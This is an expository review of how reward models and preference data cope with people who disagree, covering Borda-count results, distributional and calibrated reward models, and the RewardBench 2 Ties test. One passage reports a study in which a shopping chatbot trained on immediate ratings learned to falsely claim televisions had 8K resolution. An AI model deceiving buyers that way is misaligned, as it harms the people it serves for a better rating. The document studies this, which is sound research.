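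Scoring responses separately can give a different result from comparing them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both kinds of judgment and found that they contradicted each other for some pairs of responses. The researchers suggest that when two responses seem about equally good, people who have to choose favor one quality over another, such as accuracy over coherence.

An annotator facing two invented answers to an unanswerable prompt needs a way to reject both. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave its annotators four options: A, B, a tie, and "both bad / cannot judge". The instructions put correctness first and used style only to break ties. The four options are a clear improvement on a choice between A and B alone, but the last one combines a judgment that both responses are bad with "cannot judge", which may mean that the annotator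 lacks the knowledge to assess them.

The wording of the question also affects people's preferences. In experiments on sequential decision tasks, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the question people were asked about each pair. Their preferences moved towards whichever mathematical model of preference the researchers had chosen, and the reward function learned from their answers improved. The paper recommends this as a way to get more usable data. The result also means that a preference dataset partly reflects how its designers phrased the question.

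In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would choose each answer. An annotator who prefers one answer can then report that only two people in ten would agree. Three annotators estimated this for 150 pairs of answers, 25 from each of six datasets, and the researchers compared their average estimate with the predictions of a widely downloaded reward model. The correlation was 0.802 on the 44 prompts with a single correct answer and 0.572 on the 106 prompts with several.

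The reward model probably is worse at predicting opinion on many-answer prompts, since its average error was larger on them, at 26 percentage points compared with 16. The lower correlation alone would be weaker evidence, because correlations tend to fall when the true values are close together, as they would be if opinion on most of these prompts were split almost evenly. The main reservation is that the researchers compared the reward model with three people's guesses about public opinion rather than with a poll.

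Padmakumar and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model. They had a language model judge each training pair ten times, then trained the reward model to separate the two scores by more when the verdicts were more lopsided. The extra gap was 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.6 for eight to two and 0 for an even split. This raised the correlation on prompts with several correct answers to 0.626 and left the other figure almost unchanged. The gain may have been modest because, even with an extra gap of 0, the usual loss still trains the model to score the response favored by the one recorded human choice above the other.

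People often describe their own standards badly, so the reasons they write down may not explain their choices. Lin and colleagues adjusted a language model to imitate each of nine experts, first using only the expert's professional background and then adding the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven experts, more accurate for one and no different for one. The result comes from one small model and one editing method. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. Still, a developer who reads "I preferred the balanced answer" should treat it as a clue and check it against further choices.

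### Stating the missing context

Pitis and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between annotators to information missing from the prompt. In their account, each annotator infers what the user probably wants and judges the responses for that user. A child and a physics student who ask why the sky is blue need different answers, so two annotators with the same values can choose different responses if one imagines the child and the other the student.

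If the possible contexts are z₁, z₂ and so on, the value of response y to prompt x is an average over them:

u(x, y) = Σ p(z | x) · u(x, z, y)

Here p(z | x) is the probability of context z given the prompt. Suppose a simple answer about the sky is worth 4 to a child and 1 to a student, and a technical answer is worth 0 to a child and 3 to a student. If 70 percent of the people who ask are children, the simple answer averages 3.1 and the technical one 0.9. A reward model that learned these averages would score the simple answer higher, which is correct for the typical user but not for any of the students.

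Pitis and colleagues use this to split a reward model's error into two parts. For a single true context, the error in the score gap between two responses is at most the error the model would make if given the context, plus the change in its predicted gap when it infers the wrong context. If models score responses well when given the context, the remaining problem is to identify the context, and recording who is asking may be a better use of annotators' time than ranking more answers.

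To test whether models can use context, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses which response is preferred. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class needs the essay with nutritional facts, while a student entering a business competition needs the one about the food industry. A small reward model matched the intended labels 51 percent of the time without the context, about chance, and 87 percent with it. After training on such examples, a model of the same size reached 98.5 percent.

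The researchers built these examples to reverse, and to be easy once the context is known, so the results don't show how much real disagreement comes from missing context. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) gives more direct evidence by comparing judgments from people and language models with and without follow-up questions and answers about what the user wanted. Adding this context could increase agreement between evaluators, and it substantially changed how often some language models beat others.

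In Zhang and colleagues' table, only 20 to 22 percent of the diverging pairs involved an underspecified task. That is a narrow estimate of how many disagreements context could settle. A broader estimate would include many of the disagreements about length and technical depth, because the right choice there also depends on who is asking. Context would help less with the bean recipes or with poems, since two people can know exactly what the user asked for and still prefer different responses.

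### Letting the system ask the person

All these forms fix the questions in advance, but a language model can also interview the person. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal bread, or what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases. Some of the 388 participants wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples instead of being interviewed.

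The interviews led to better predictions than the written descriptions did in most comparisons, though the advantage was statistically significant only for articles and email addresses. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing. Some of the written descriptions were also wrong. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. The researchers also compared the two groups' answers to the test cases and saw no sign that talking to GPT-4 had changed people's views.

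More recent work tries to choose the most useful question. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm that carries coffee and has learned too little about one aspect of the task, such as how far to stay from a person. The method shows the user two movements that differ in that aspect, with an explanation telling the user to focus on it. In a study with 12 participants and ten comparisons per task, the choice of question and the explanation each improved what the robot learned, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the comparisons easier to answer.

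Focusing attention on one aspect also has drawbacks. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named aspect relative to the others, and another preferred to balance everything. In simulations with one poorly taught aspect, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to trade that aspect off against the rest. The system that participants used was also given a correct list of what the robot had failed to learn. Only a handful of distances and angles matter when a robot carries coffee, but nobody has a comparable list for the question about fear and love, so a system would first have to work out what it needed to ask.

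### Asking after the consequences are known

Annotators usually judge a reply before anyone has acted on it, so they have to predict whether it will help, and the reply itself can distort that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this by training two versions of a shopping chatbot, one on judgments made straight after the conversation and the other on judgments made after a simulated purchase had shown whether the product met the customer's needs. During training, a language model made these judgments in place of people. The version trained on immediate judgments learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

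The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people. They scored benefit as −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Result in the human study | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
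| Satisfaction once the outcome was known, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the buyer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost identical, so an annotator who judged by that alone could not have told which chatbot was misleading people. Waiting for the outcome also avoids some disagreement, because annotators can see what happened instead of having to predict it.

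The method works best when an outcome arrives quickly and is clearly connected to the advice. A buyer can soon check whether a television has 8K resolution. But a manager who decides to be loved rather than feared may not know for years whether it was a good idea, and a sensible investment can lose money through bad luck. Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes to avoid the wait, but the simulation then has to predict them correctly. On contested prompts, people may also disagree about whether the same outcome was good.

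A user's next message is an easier source of hindsight, and later turns can also show whether a clarifying question was worth asking. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses complaints and corrections to identify which parts of the previous reply to discourage. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects. The signal comes from the person who asked the question, so nobody has to guess what they meant. But the user has to notice the problem, and one who likes the sentence about strength and compassion may thank the chatbot instead of objecting.

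## Whether one score can stand for people who disagree

Few preference datasets record what the user meant or how the advice turned out, so they mix the choices of people who wanted different things. The reward model still gives each response a single number, and the training loss determines how much each person's wishes count towards it.

### The voting rule in the loss

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's preferences but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be an annotator's income, the meaning they read into a prompt, or the instructions they followed. They proved that ordinary preference learning then ranks responses by Borda count, a rule better known from elections. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged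 over all the responses:

BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ P(a over b)

Here n is the number of responses, and the sum runs over every response b. A response's comparison with itself counts as one half.

When training has minimized the loss, a response's predicted shares of people's choices against each of its rivals add up to the same total as its actual shares. A higher score means a higher predicted total, so the response that people chose most often overall gets the highest score, regardless of how much each person cared about the choice.

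The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a model that can give any response any score. Real training doesn't meet these conditions. Many datasets contain only two responses per prompt, so the Borda winner is the majority's choice, and a neural network's scores for one prompt also depend on what it learned from other prompts. The theorem therefore describes the scores that would minimize the loss under ideal conditions more than the scores any particular reward model gives. In a small simulation, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores stayed close to the Borda count and differed from the average value.

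### A response that suits everyone can come second

Suppose 60 percent of users mean reading 1 of an ambiguous prompt and 40 percent mean reading 2. Response A answers only reading 1, B answers only reading 2, and C answers both but is somewhat longer. Users value a response that answers only their own reading at 1, C at 0.9, and a response that answers only the other reading at 0.

| Response | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda count |
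|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

Answer A beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40, and C beats B by the same margin. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. Training on these scores pushes the policy towards A, which is useless to 40 percent of users. Choosing C instead would lower utility by 0.1 for each user in the majority and raise it by 0.9 for each user in the minority.

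The comparisons don't show how large these gains and losses are. If C were worth only 0.3 to everyone, it would have the lowest average value of the three, but every user would make the same choices and the scores would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the order of the average values, even with unlimited data.

Scores do follow average value if hidden context acts like ordinary noise, adding independent variation of the same kind to every response. This is close to assuming that annotators share one ranking and make random errors. The condition fails here because what the user meant entirely determines the value of A but has no effect on the value of C.

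The ranking can also change when someone adds another response. Suppose D answers reading 2 badly and is worth 0.5 to the people who meant that reading and nothing to the others. Everyone prefers C to D, but only 60 percent prefer A to D. C's Borda count rises to 0.625 and A's to 0.575, so C now ranks first, even though nobody changed their mind about A or C.

Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 40 percent who want B claimed to prefer C to B, C's count in the original example would rise to 0.63 and overtake A's. They would then get a response worth 0.9 to them instead of one worth nothing.

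Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, and the students who depend on it lose far more than the others gain. But Borda count also has an advantage over averaging, which gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences. They warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

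### How reward models score divided pairs

A single score might still be useful if it at least showed when people disagreed. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and examining 500 held-out pairs of responses from each dataset. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's ratings, treated the most divided pairs more like clear wins than like ties. It scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on which was better, 1.34 when they had significant preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie.

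The researchers then tested how well a small score gap identifies divided pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen pair from the rest. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Their Bradley–Terry models had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, had AUROCs of 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

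Training on every annotator's vote instead of only the majority's choice made almost no difference. This is surprising because an evenly split vote should bring the two responses' scores closer together, just as a tie does.

LLM judges also tended to pick a winner when annotators disagreed. With a widely used judging prompt, a judge picked a winner in 73.1 percent of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and in 76.0 percent of the pairs on which they were most divided. The judge could declare a tie, and it did so more often when annotators had also declared one.

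### Division among people and doubt in the model

People can disagree about which response is better, and a reward model can also be unsure how many people prefer each one because it has seen too little data. Suppose three out of four annotators prefer A to B. The best estimate of the share who prefer A is 75 percent, but if the population were evenly divided, at least three of four annotators would still choose A 31 percent of the time. If 300 out of 400 annotators prefer A, the true share is very probably between 70 and 80 percent. The larger sample removes most of the uncertainty about the share, but about a quarter of people still prefer B.

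Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. A developer who mistakes people's disagreement over a pair of answers for a lack of data may waste money on more labels that only confirm the disagreement.

A model's predicted shares are calibrated if, across all the pairs for which it predicts that 70 percent of people prefer a response, an average of 70 percent do, and the same holds for its other predictions. The model can be calibrated even if every individual prediction is wrong. If the true share is 100 percent for half of those pairs and 40 percent for the other half, the average is right, but each prediction is off by 30 percentage points. The squared error on each pair shows this, because it is 0.09 here and would be 0 if the predictions matched the true shares.

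To check whether a model's uncertainty estimates are calibrated, we need a range around each estimate. Suppose a model gives a 90 percent interval, such as 60 to 80 percent, for the share of people who prefer the first answer in each of 100 pairs. About 90 of those intervals should contain the true share. If only 60 do, the model is overconfident.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts how scores would vary across people. The simplest version gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats people's scores as normally distributed around the mean. The predicted share who prefer A is then

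P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If A has a mean of 2 and B a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the predicted share is 92 percent. With standard deviations of 2, it falls to 64 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues train the model by minimising −log P(A over B) whenever an annotator prefers A, as in ordinary training but with two outputs for each response.

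They tested the idea on data with a known hidden context. Half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and the reward model's input didn't include the criterion. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which one applied. In the two models trained on a single criterion, the text of the response accounted for 89 and 77 percent of the predicted variation in scores. In a model trained on the mixture it accounted for 53 percent, so the predicted spread did grow when the criterion varied and was missing from the input.

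Zhang and colleagues trained the model on more of what annotators had recorded. They treated a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant preference. The model learned to match the proportion of annotators who gave each verdict. To find pairs that divided annotators, they looked for a small difference in means and large standard deviations.

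The five-class model drops the assumption that scores are normally distributed. It predicts the proportion of annotators who will give a response each score from 1 to 5, and flags the response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. If half of all annotators would give a poem a 1 and half a 5, the five-class model can represent that split, whereas a normal distribution would peak at 3, a score none of them would give.

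| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority verdicts | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original training | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, revised training | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five classes | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

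The revised mean-and-variance model predicts individual preferences as well as the Bradley–Terry models do, and it also helps somewhat to identify the pairs people disagree on. The improvement is modest, because at an AUROC of 0.615 the detector still ranks a randomly chosen divided pair below another randomly chosen pair almost two times in five. The five-class model does better, but it needs separate ratings for each response, which most preference datasets don't contain.

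Comparisons alone also don't fix the scale of the spread, so a predicted spread of 2 has no meaning by itself. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted shares unchanged. For example, means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 2 give a predicted share of 64 percent for the first answer, as do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 20.

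Their solution is to label some responses against two fixed standards of quality, which they call anchors. Let τ₁ be the lower standard and τ₂ the higher one, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response meets them. With z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), the standard deviation and mean are

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σ · z₁

Suppose the standards are 0 and 1. If a response meets the lower standard 84 percent of the time and the higher standard 50 percent of the time, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If it instead meets the lower standard 98 percent of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 0.5.

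A small reward model trained on MultiPref with anchor labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4 percent on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 71.7 percent for a Bradley–Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it scored slightly lower than the Bradley–Terry model, at 58.2 percent against 59.3. Part of the gain on RewardBench may come from copying a stronger scorer, because the baselines didn't receive the anchor labels. More importantly, the labels came from other reward models and LLM judges, so they can set the scale of the scores but contain no direct evidence about how widely people differ.

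Adding a spread to the score doesn't by itself rank response C above A either. In the mean-and-variance formula, a majority prefers A to C only if A has the higher mean. Any such model that correctly predicts the 60–40 votes must therefore give A the higher mean, even though C has the higher average value. Anchor labels from the users themselves could reveal this error, since C would meet a moderate standard for everyone.

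The most flexible approach so far uses a technique from image generation. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to turn random noise, in small steps, into a plausible score for a response. Running it 32 times produces 32 scores, which can form any number of clusters. The main version was trained on 569,000 examples rated on up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence.

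The researchers compared the diffusion model's predictions with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the predicted scores would have to move by an average of 0.80 points, on a scale from 0 to 4, to match the human ratings. Using the overall distribution of ratings as the prediction for every response gave an average of 1.03. For correctness, the diffusion model was ahead on this measure but slightly behind on two others.

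The model predicted separate clusters of scores more often when people disagreed more. It did so in 63.2 percent of cases where human ratings of helpfulness included both low and high scores, but also in 37.6 percent of cases where the ratings differed by at most one point. A cluster at each end of the scale is therefore weak evidence that people disagree about a particular response. A second version of the model learned from comparisons between responses. Comparisons contain no scores to imitate, so the researchers supplied artificial scores with a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected response.

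### Matching the share directly

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward models, each with its own consistent ranking of responses. Every model votes on each pair of responses with a fixed weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for each pair, the weighted share of models that prefer a response equals the share of people who prefer it.

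For the ambiguous prompt, two models are enough to reproduce all three votes exactly. One ranks the responses A, C, B and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4. The single set of Bradley–Terry scores can't match the votes, because it predicts that 63 percent prefer A to B and 57 percent prefer A to C, when both shares are 60 percent.

However, a set of models can match every vote share without matching people's actual rankings. Five equally weighted models with the rankings ABC, ACB, BAC, CAB and CBA would produce the same three shares. C is the favourite of 40 percent of that set, but of nobody in the real population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't show which mixture of rankings is right, and they aim only to find one that fits the data.

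They proved that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error that the developer will accept. Finding a perfect set can take an impractical amount of computation, so they build the set one model at a time. They train the first model on the share of annotators who preferred each response, and each later model on the errors that remain. After each addition, they adjust all the weights.

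On four datasets, two to four models were often enough to predict the split in people's preferences better than any single model that always votes with the majority. That is a weak baseline, because such a model can only predict 0 or 100 percent. If 75 percent of people prefer A, its squared error is at least 0.0625, while a Bradley–Terry model could predict 75 percent exactly. The comparison shows that the method can represent disagreement, but not that it predicts shares better than ordinary scores do.

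An LLM judge can simply state the share as a number. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to do this, either by showing them the share of ten votes on each pair or by rewarding them after a single vote. For a single vote, the reward is

1 − (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability that B is preferred, and y is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 otherwise. If 70 percent of voters prefer B, a judge that states 70 percent earns 0.79 on average. Stating 50 percent earns 0.75 and stating 100 percent earns 0.70, so the judge does best by reporting the true share, although it never sees more than one vote per pair.

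With the same total number of votes, one vote on each of 50,000 prompts gave better results than ten votes on each of 5,000. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the squared error fell from 0.126 to 0.076. Calibration also improved, but a simple rescaling of the untrained model's probabilities gave a slightly lower average calibration error (0.083 compared with 0.088).

In this experiment, however, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash cast the votes by choosing between the responses while playing randomly selected characters, so the judges learned the spread of opinion in a simulated population. In a separate test with human labels, the trained Gemma model agreed with the majority of three annotators 73 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4. That is evidence that the model can predict the majority, but little evidence of whether its stated shares match those of real people.

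### Measuring the model's own doubt

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of estimating how much a reward model's scores might change with more data. One common method trains several small scoring layers from different random starting points and measures how much their scores differ. Another estimates which scoring layers are plausible given the data. Each method gives a score r and an uncertainty u, which developers use to set a range from r − βu to r + βu, where β controls the width.

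Uncertainty in the scores makes the predicted preference uncertain too. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, but each score could be off by up to 0.5, the true gap could be anywhere from 0 to 2. The predicted share of people who prefer A could be anywhere from 50 to 88 percent.

Several reward models can therefore disagree for two reasons. In Halpern and colleagues' method, they disagree because people do, and they should keep disagreeing however much data arrives. The models in *RewardUQ* disagree because the data are consistent with several answers, and they should converge as the data rule more of those answers out. A developer can't tell these two kinds of disagreement apart from the scores alone, and has to know how the models were trained.

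No method performed best in every test. Methods that kept the underlying language model fixed did much better when that model had already learned from millions of preference pairs. Results improved less and less as models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

The ranges appeared well calibrated, but a model could have passed the test by making all its ranges extremely wide, because the test penalised lower limits only for being too high and upper limits only for being too low. The paper therefore also scores models on how often they are confidently right and confidently wrong. Each pair in its test data has one preferred response, so the results concern doubt about which response was labelled as preferred. They don't show whether a model can distinguish that doubt from real disagreement among people.

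### What training should do with a known spread

A developer who could measure the spread reliably would still have to decide what to do with it. The simplest choice is to maximise the average value, which would select C in the example. Individual ratings can supply that average, though comparisons can't. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a model fitted to ratings by least squares learns the average value of each response, even with hidden context. However, people use rating scales differently, and it is hard to check whether one person's 0.9 is worth as much as another's. Anyone who gives only top and bottom marks would also have more influence than a moderate rater.

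A more cautious approach penalises responses that divide people, for instance by using μ − kσ as the reward. This can prevent serious harm. On 187 prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data preferred the unsafe response 25.1 percent of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues reduced this to 13.4 percent by scoring each response near the bottom of its predicted range, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

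The benefits are smaller for ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from their diffusion model's scores. This improved best-of-N selection in every setting, but always by less than 0.4 percentage points. Fang and colleagues found that scoring each response toward the low end of its predicted range led to better selections, though they used another reward model to judge the results.

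The objection to a penalty is that it favours bland responses. Suppose half of readers rate a poem 5 and half rate it 2, while everyone rates another poem 3. The first has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so with k = 0.4 it scores 2.9, below the other poem's 3. The same penalty would help the sentence about balancing strength with compassion compete with a verdict on whether to be feared or loved. Disagreement among readers doesn't by itself make a response worse. Penalising the reward model's uncertainty is easier to defend, because a policy can exploit scores that rest on little evidence.

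A personalised system would give A to users who mean reading 1 and B to the others. If it guesses correctly with probability g, and a right guess is worth 1 and a wrong guess nothing, the average value is g. Personalising therefore beats giving everyone C only if the system is right more than 90 percent of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, so demographic information may not be enough to reach that accuracy. On contested questions, even accurate personalisation could reinforce users' biases, since the chatbot would always match their views.

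The last option is to offer several answers. With a calibrated set of reward models, a developer can train one policy on each, then show the user all the replies or combine them into one. Halpern and colleagues also suggest picking a policy at random in proportion to its weight. That would preserve variety in stories or images, but it works badly for the ambiguous prompt. A user would get the right reading only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), compared with 60 percent if everyone got A.

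Showing several answers takes more of the user's time, and a list of positions can be a way to avoid a question that has a good answer. On highly contested or sensitive subjects, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral reply or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the spread of opinion, though they add that a reply can look neutral and still frame the question in a biased way. A developer who wants one policy to write replies like C also needs a reward that favours those replies. Collecting more votes that split 60–40 for A won't produce such a reward, but asking people how useful each reply was to them could.

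## Scoring several equally good answers

Suppose 25 people compare "red" and "green" as replies to "Name a color of the rainbow", and all of them say that neither is better. This is a tie. Another 25 people compare two replies to a user choosing between new Zara sneakers and used Adidas ones. Twelve strongly prefer the first reply, twelve strongly prefer the second, and one has no preference. This is a split. In each case, the best-fitting scores for the two replies are equal.

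Mistakes in the scores have different consequences, however. If the reward model scores one sneaker reply above the other, the chatbot will give about half its users the reply they dislike. If it scores "red" above "green", no single user is worse off, and the only harm is that the chatbot says "red" in every conversation. This repetition hardly matters for colours, but it matters more for metaphors, business names and novel plots.

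### The Ties test

Malik and colleagues included a test of tied answers in RewardBench 2. It has 102 prompts, written by hand with some help from AI models, and each has several correct answers. A reward model scores the answers one by one, and its result depends on two conditions:

- Accuracy: the lowest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong answer.
- Margin: the gap between those two answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers.

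The benchmark combines these conditions in a weighted score. Here is how three invented reward models would do on the rainbow prompt, with three correct colours and two wrong ones:

| Reward model | Red | Green | Indigo | Brown | Pink | Lowest correct minus highest wrong | Spread among correct | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | Both |
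| Y | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | Accuracy only |
| Z | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 2.3 | Neither |

Model Y ranks every correct colour above every wrong one, but a policy would gain six times as much reward by switching from indigo to red, both correct, as by switching from brown, which is wrong, to indigo. Most of the training signal would then narrow the range of correct answers the policy gives.

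The margin condition gets harder to meet as the number of correct answers grows, because their highest and lowest scores tend to be further apart. If the scores of correct answers vary at random along a bell curve, the expected gap is 2.4 times as large for seven answers as for two.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall average in the paper's ranking, scored 81.2 out of 100 on Ties. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, which the paper counts as an LLM judge, had the best Ties score, 90.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also used as a judge, scored 67.2. With 102 prompts, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance, though one of more than 20 probably isn't.

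When Malik and colleagues asked LLM judges to rate responses from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several candidates the same rating. Ties help on this test, because a judge that gives every colour of the rainbow a 10 has no spread among the correct answers. But they make the ratings of little use for choosing between a good poem and a slightly better one.

Training choices have a large effect on the Ties score. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 after training on one preference dataset, 56.0 after training on another and 87.6 after training on both. Those built on a different language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, scored 56.1 and 57.5 after training on a single dataset and only 60.6 after training on both. With Tulu 3 8B SFT and a single dataset, scores ranged from 31.1 to 58.2 when only the learning rate and the number of passes through the data changed.

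A developer could easily overlook a low Ties score. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. A reward model's overall RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with how well its picks did, but the correlation for Ties was lower. The researchers say this is because none of the problems directly tests the skill that Ties measures. A developer who chose a reward model by its results in mathematics would have little reason to notice that it always favoured the same colour.

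### Twenty-five ratings for every answer

People agree about which colours are in the rainbow, so results on the Ties test may not carry over to metaphors or advice. Jiang and colleagues collected human judgments on more typical requests. For each of 50 prompts from Infinity-Chat, they sorted answers from many language models into 15 clusters and picked one answer from each cluster for variety. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. For each prompt, 25 people also compared each of ten pairs of answers, which gave another 12,500 judgments.

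They compared the average human judgments with scores from six reward models, four LLM judges and 56 language models. The four judges were really two models, GPT-4o and the smaller Prometheus, each with two sets of instructions. The 56 language models didn't judge anything. Their score was how predictable they found the wording of an answer, which researchers measure by perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier words) )

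N is the number of words or word fragments in the answer, and p is the probability the model gave each one. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and the study treated it as a sign of quality.

Across all 750 rated answers, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for a measure of how predictable the text was, 0.33 for the reward models and 0.31 for the judges. (The paper's main text calls these Pearson correlations, which measure how well points fit a straight line, but its appendix tables label them Spearman correlations, which compare rankings.) Developers train reward models to predict what people like, yet on these prompts they did no better than the predictability measure. The reward models' correlations ranged from 0.46 for a small model from the Allen Institute for AI to 0.08 for a much larger one from Nvidia. On the comparisons, the average for the six reward models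 was only about 0.20.

The correlations fell further when Jiang and colleagues kept only answers of similar quality. After they removed answers with unusually high or low ratings, leaving 598 of the 750, the reward models' average correlation was 0.21. On the 60 percent of pairs that annotators most often called similar, it was about 0.09. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models match human judgment less well when several answers are about equally good.

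A low correlation among equally good answers isn't necessarily a fault, though. If 15 metaphors were equally good, their average ratings would still differ slightly by chance. A perfect reward model would ignore those differences and give all 15 the same score, so its scores couldn't be used to predict which metaphors were rated higher. A bad reward model that gave them very different scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. The margin condition in the Ties test can distinguish these two models because it measures the size of the gaps between scores.

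### How much of the fall comes from a narrower range

As with Padmakumar and colleagues' results, a narrower range of quality could also explain a lower correlation. Suppose a reward model's score is a fixed multiple of the average human rating plus random error. Let r be the correlation across all answers, and let u be the spread of ratings in a subset divided by the spread in the full set. The correlation in the subset is then

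r′ = u · r / √(1 − r² + u² · r²)

The study's appendix contains the numbers for a rough check. In one analysis, Jiang and colleagues found the narrowest band of ratings that contained 80, 60 or 40 percent of all the answers. If ratings follow a bell curve, the formula predicts these correlations for the reward models, starting from 0.33:

| Answers kept | Remaining spread of ratings | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
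|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 46% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The narrower range is enough to explain roughly the whole fall, which leaves little for a special weakness with similar answers to explain. The perfect match in the last row is partly luck, because the real ratings won't follow a bell curve exactly. But two other ways of choosing similar answers from the whole pool left the correlation at 0.16, which is higher than the formula predicts.

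The researchers also tried choosing the most similar answers separately for each prompt. When they kept 40 percent of the answers, the correlation hardly fell, staying between 0.28 and 0.33. This isn't strong evidence that reward models can compare similar answers, because some prompts receive better answers than others, and those differences remain when all the prompts are analysed together. A reward model could keep its correlation by giving higher scores to answers on prompts that tend to get good ones, even if it couldn't predict which of two metaphors people liked more. Calculating the correlation within each prompt and then averaging would be a better test.

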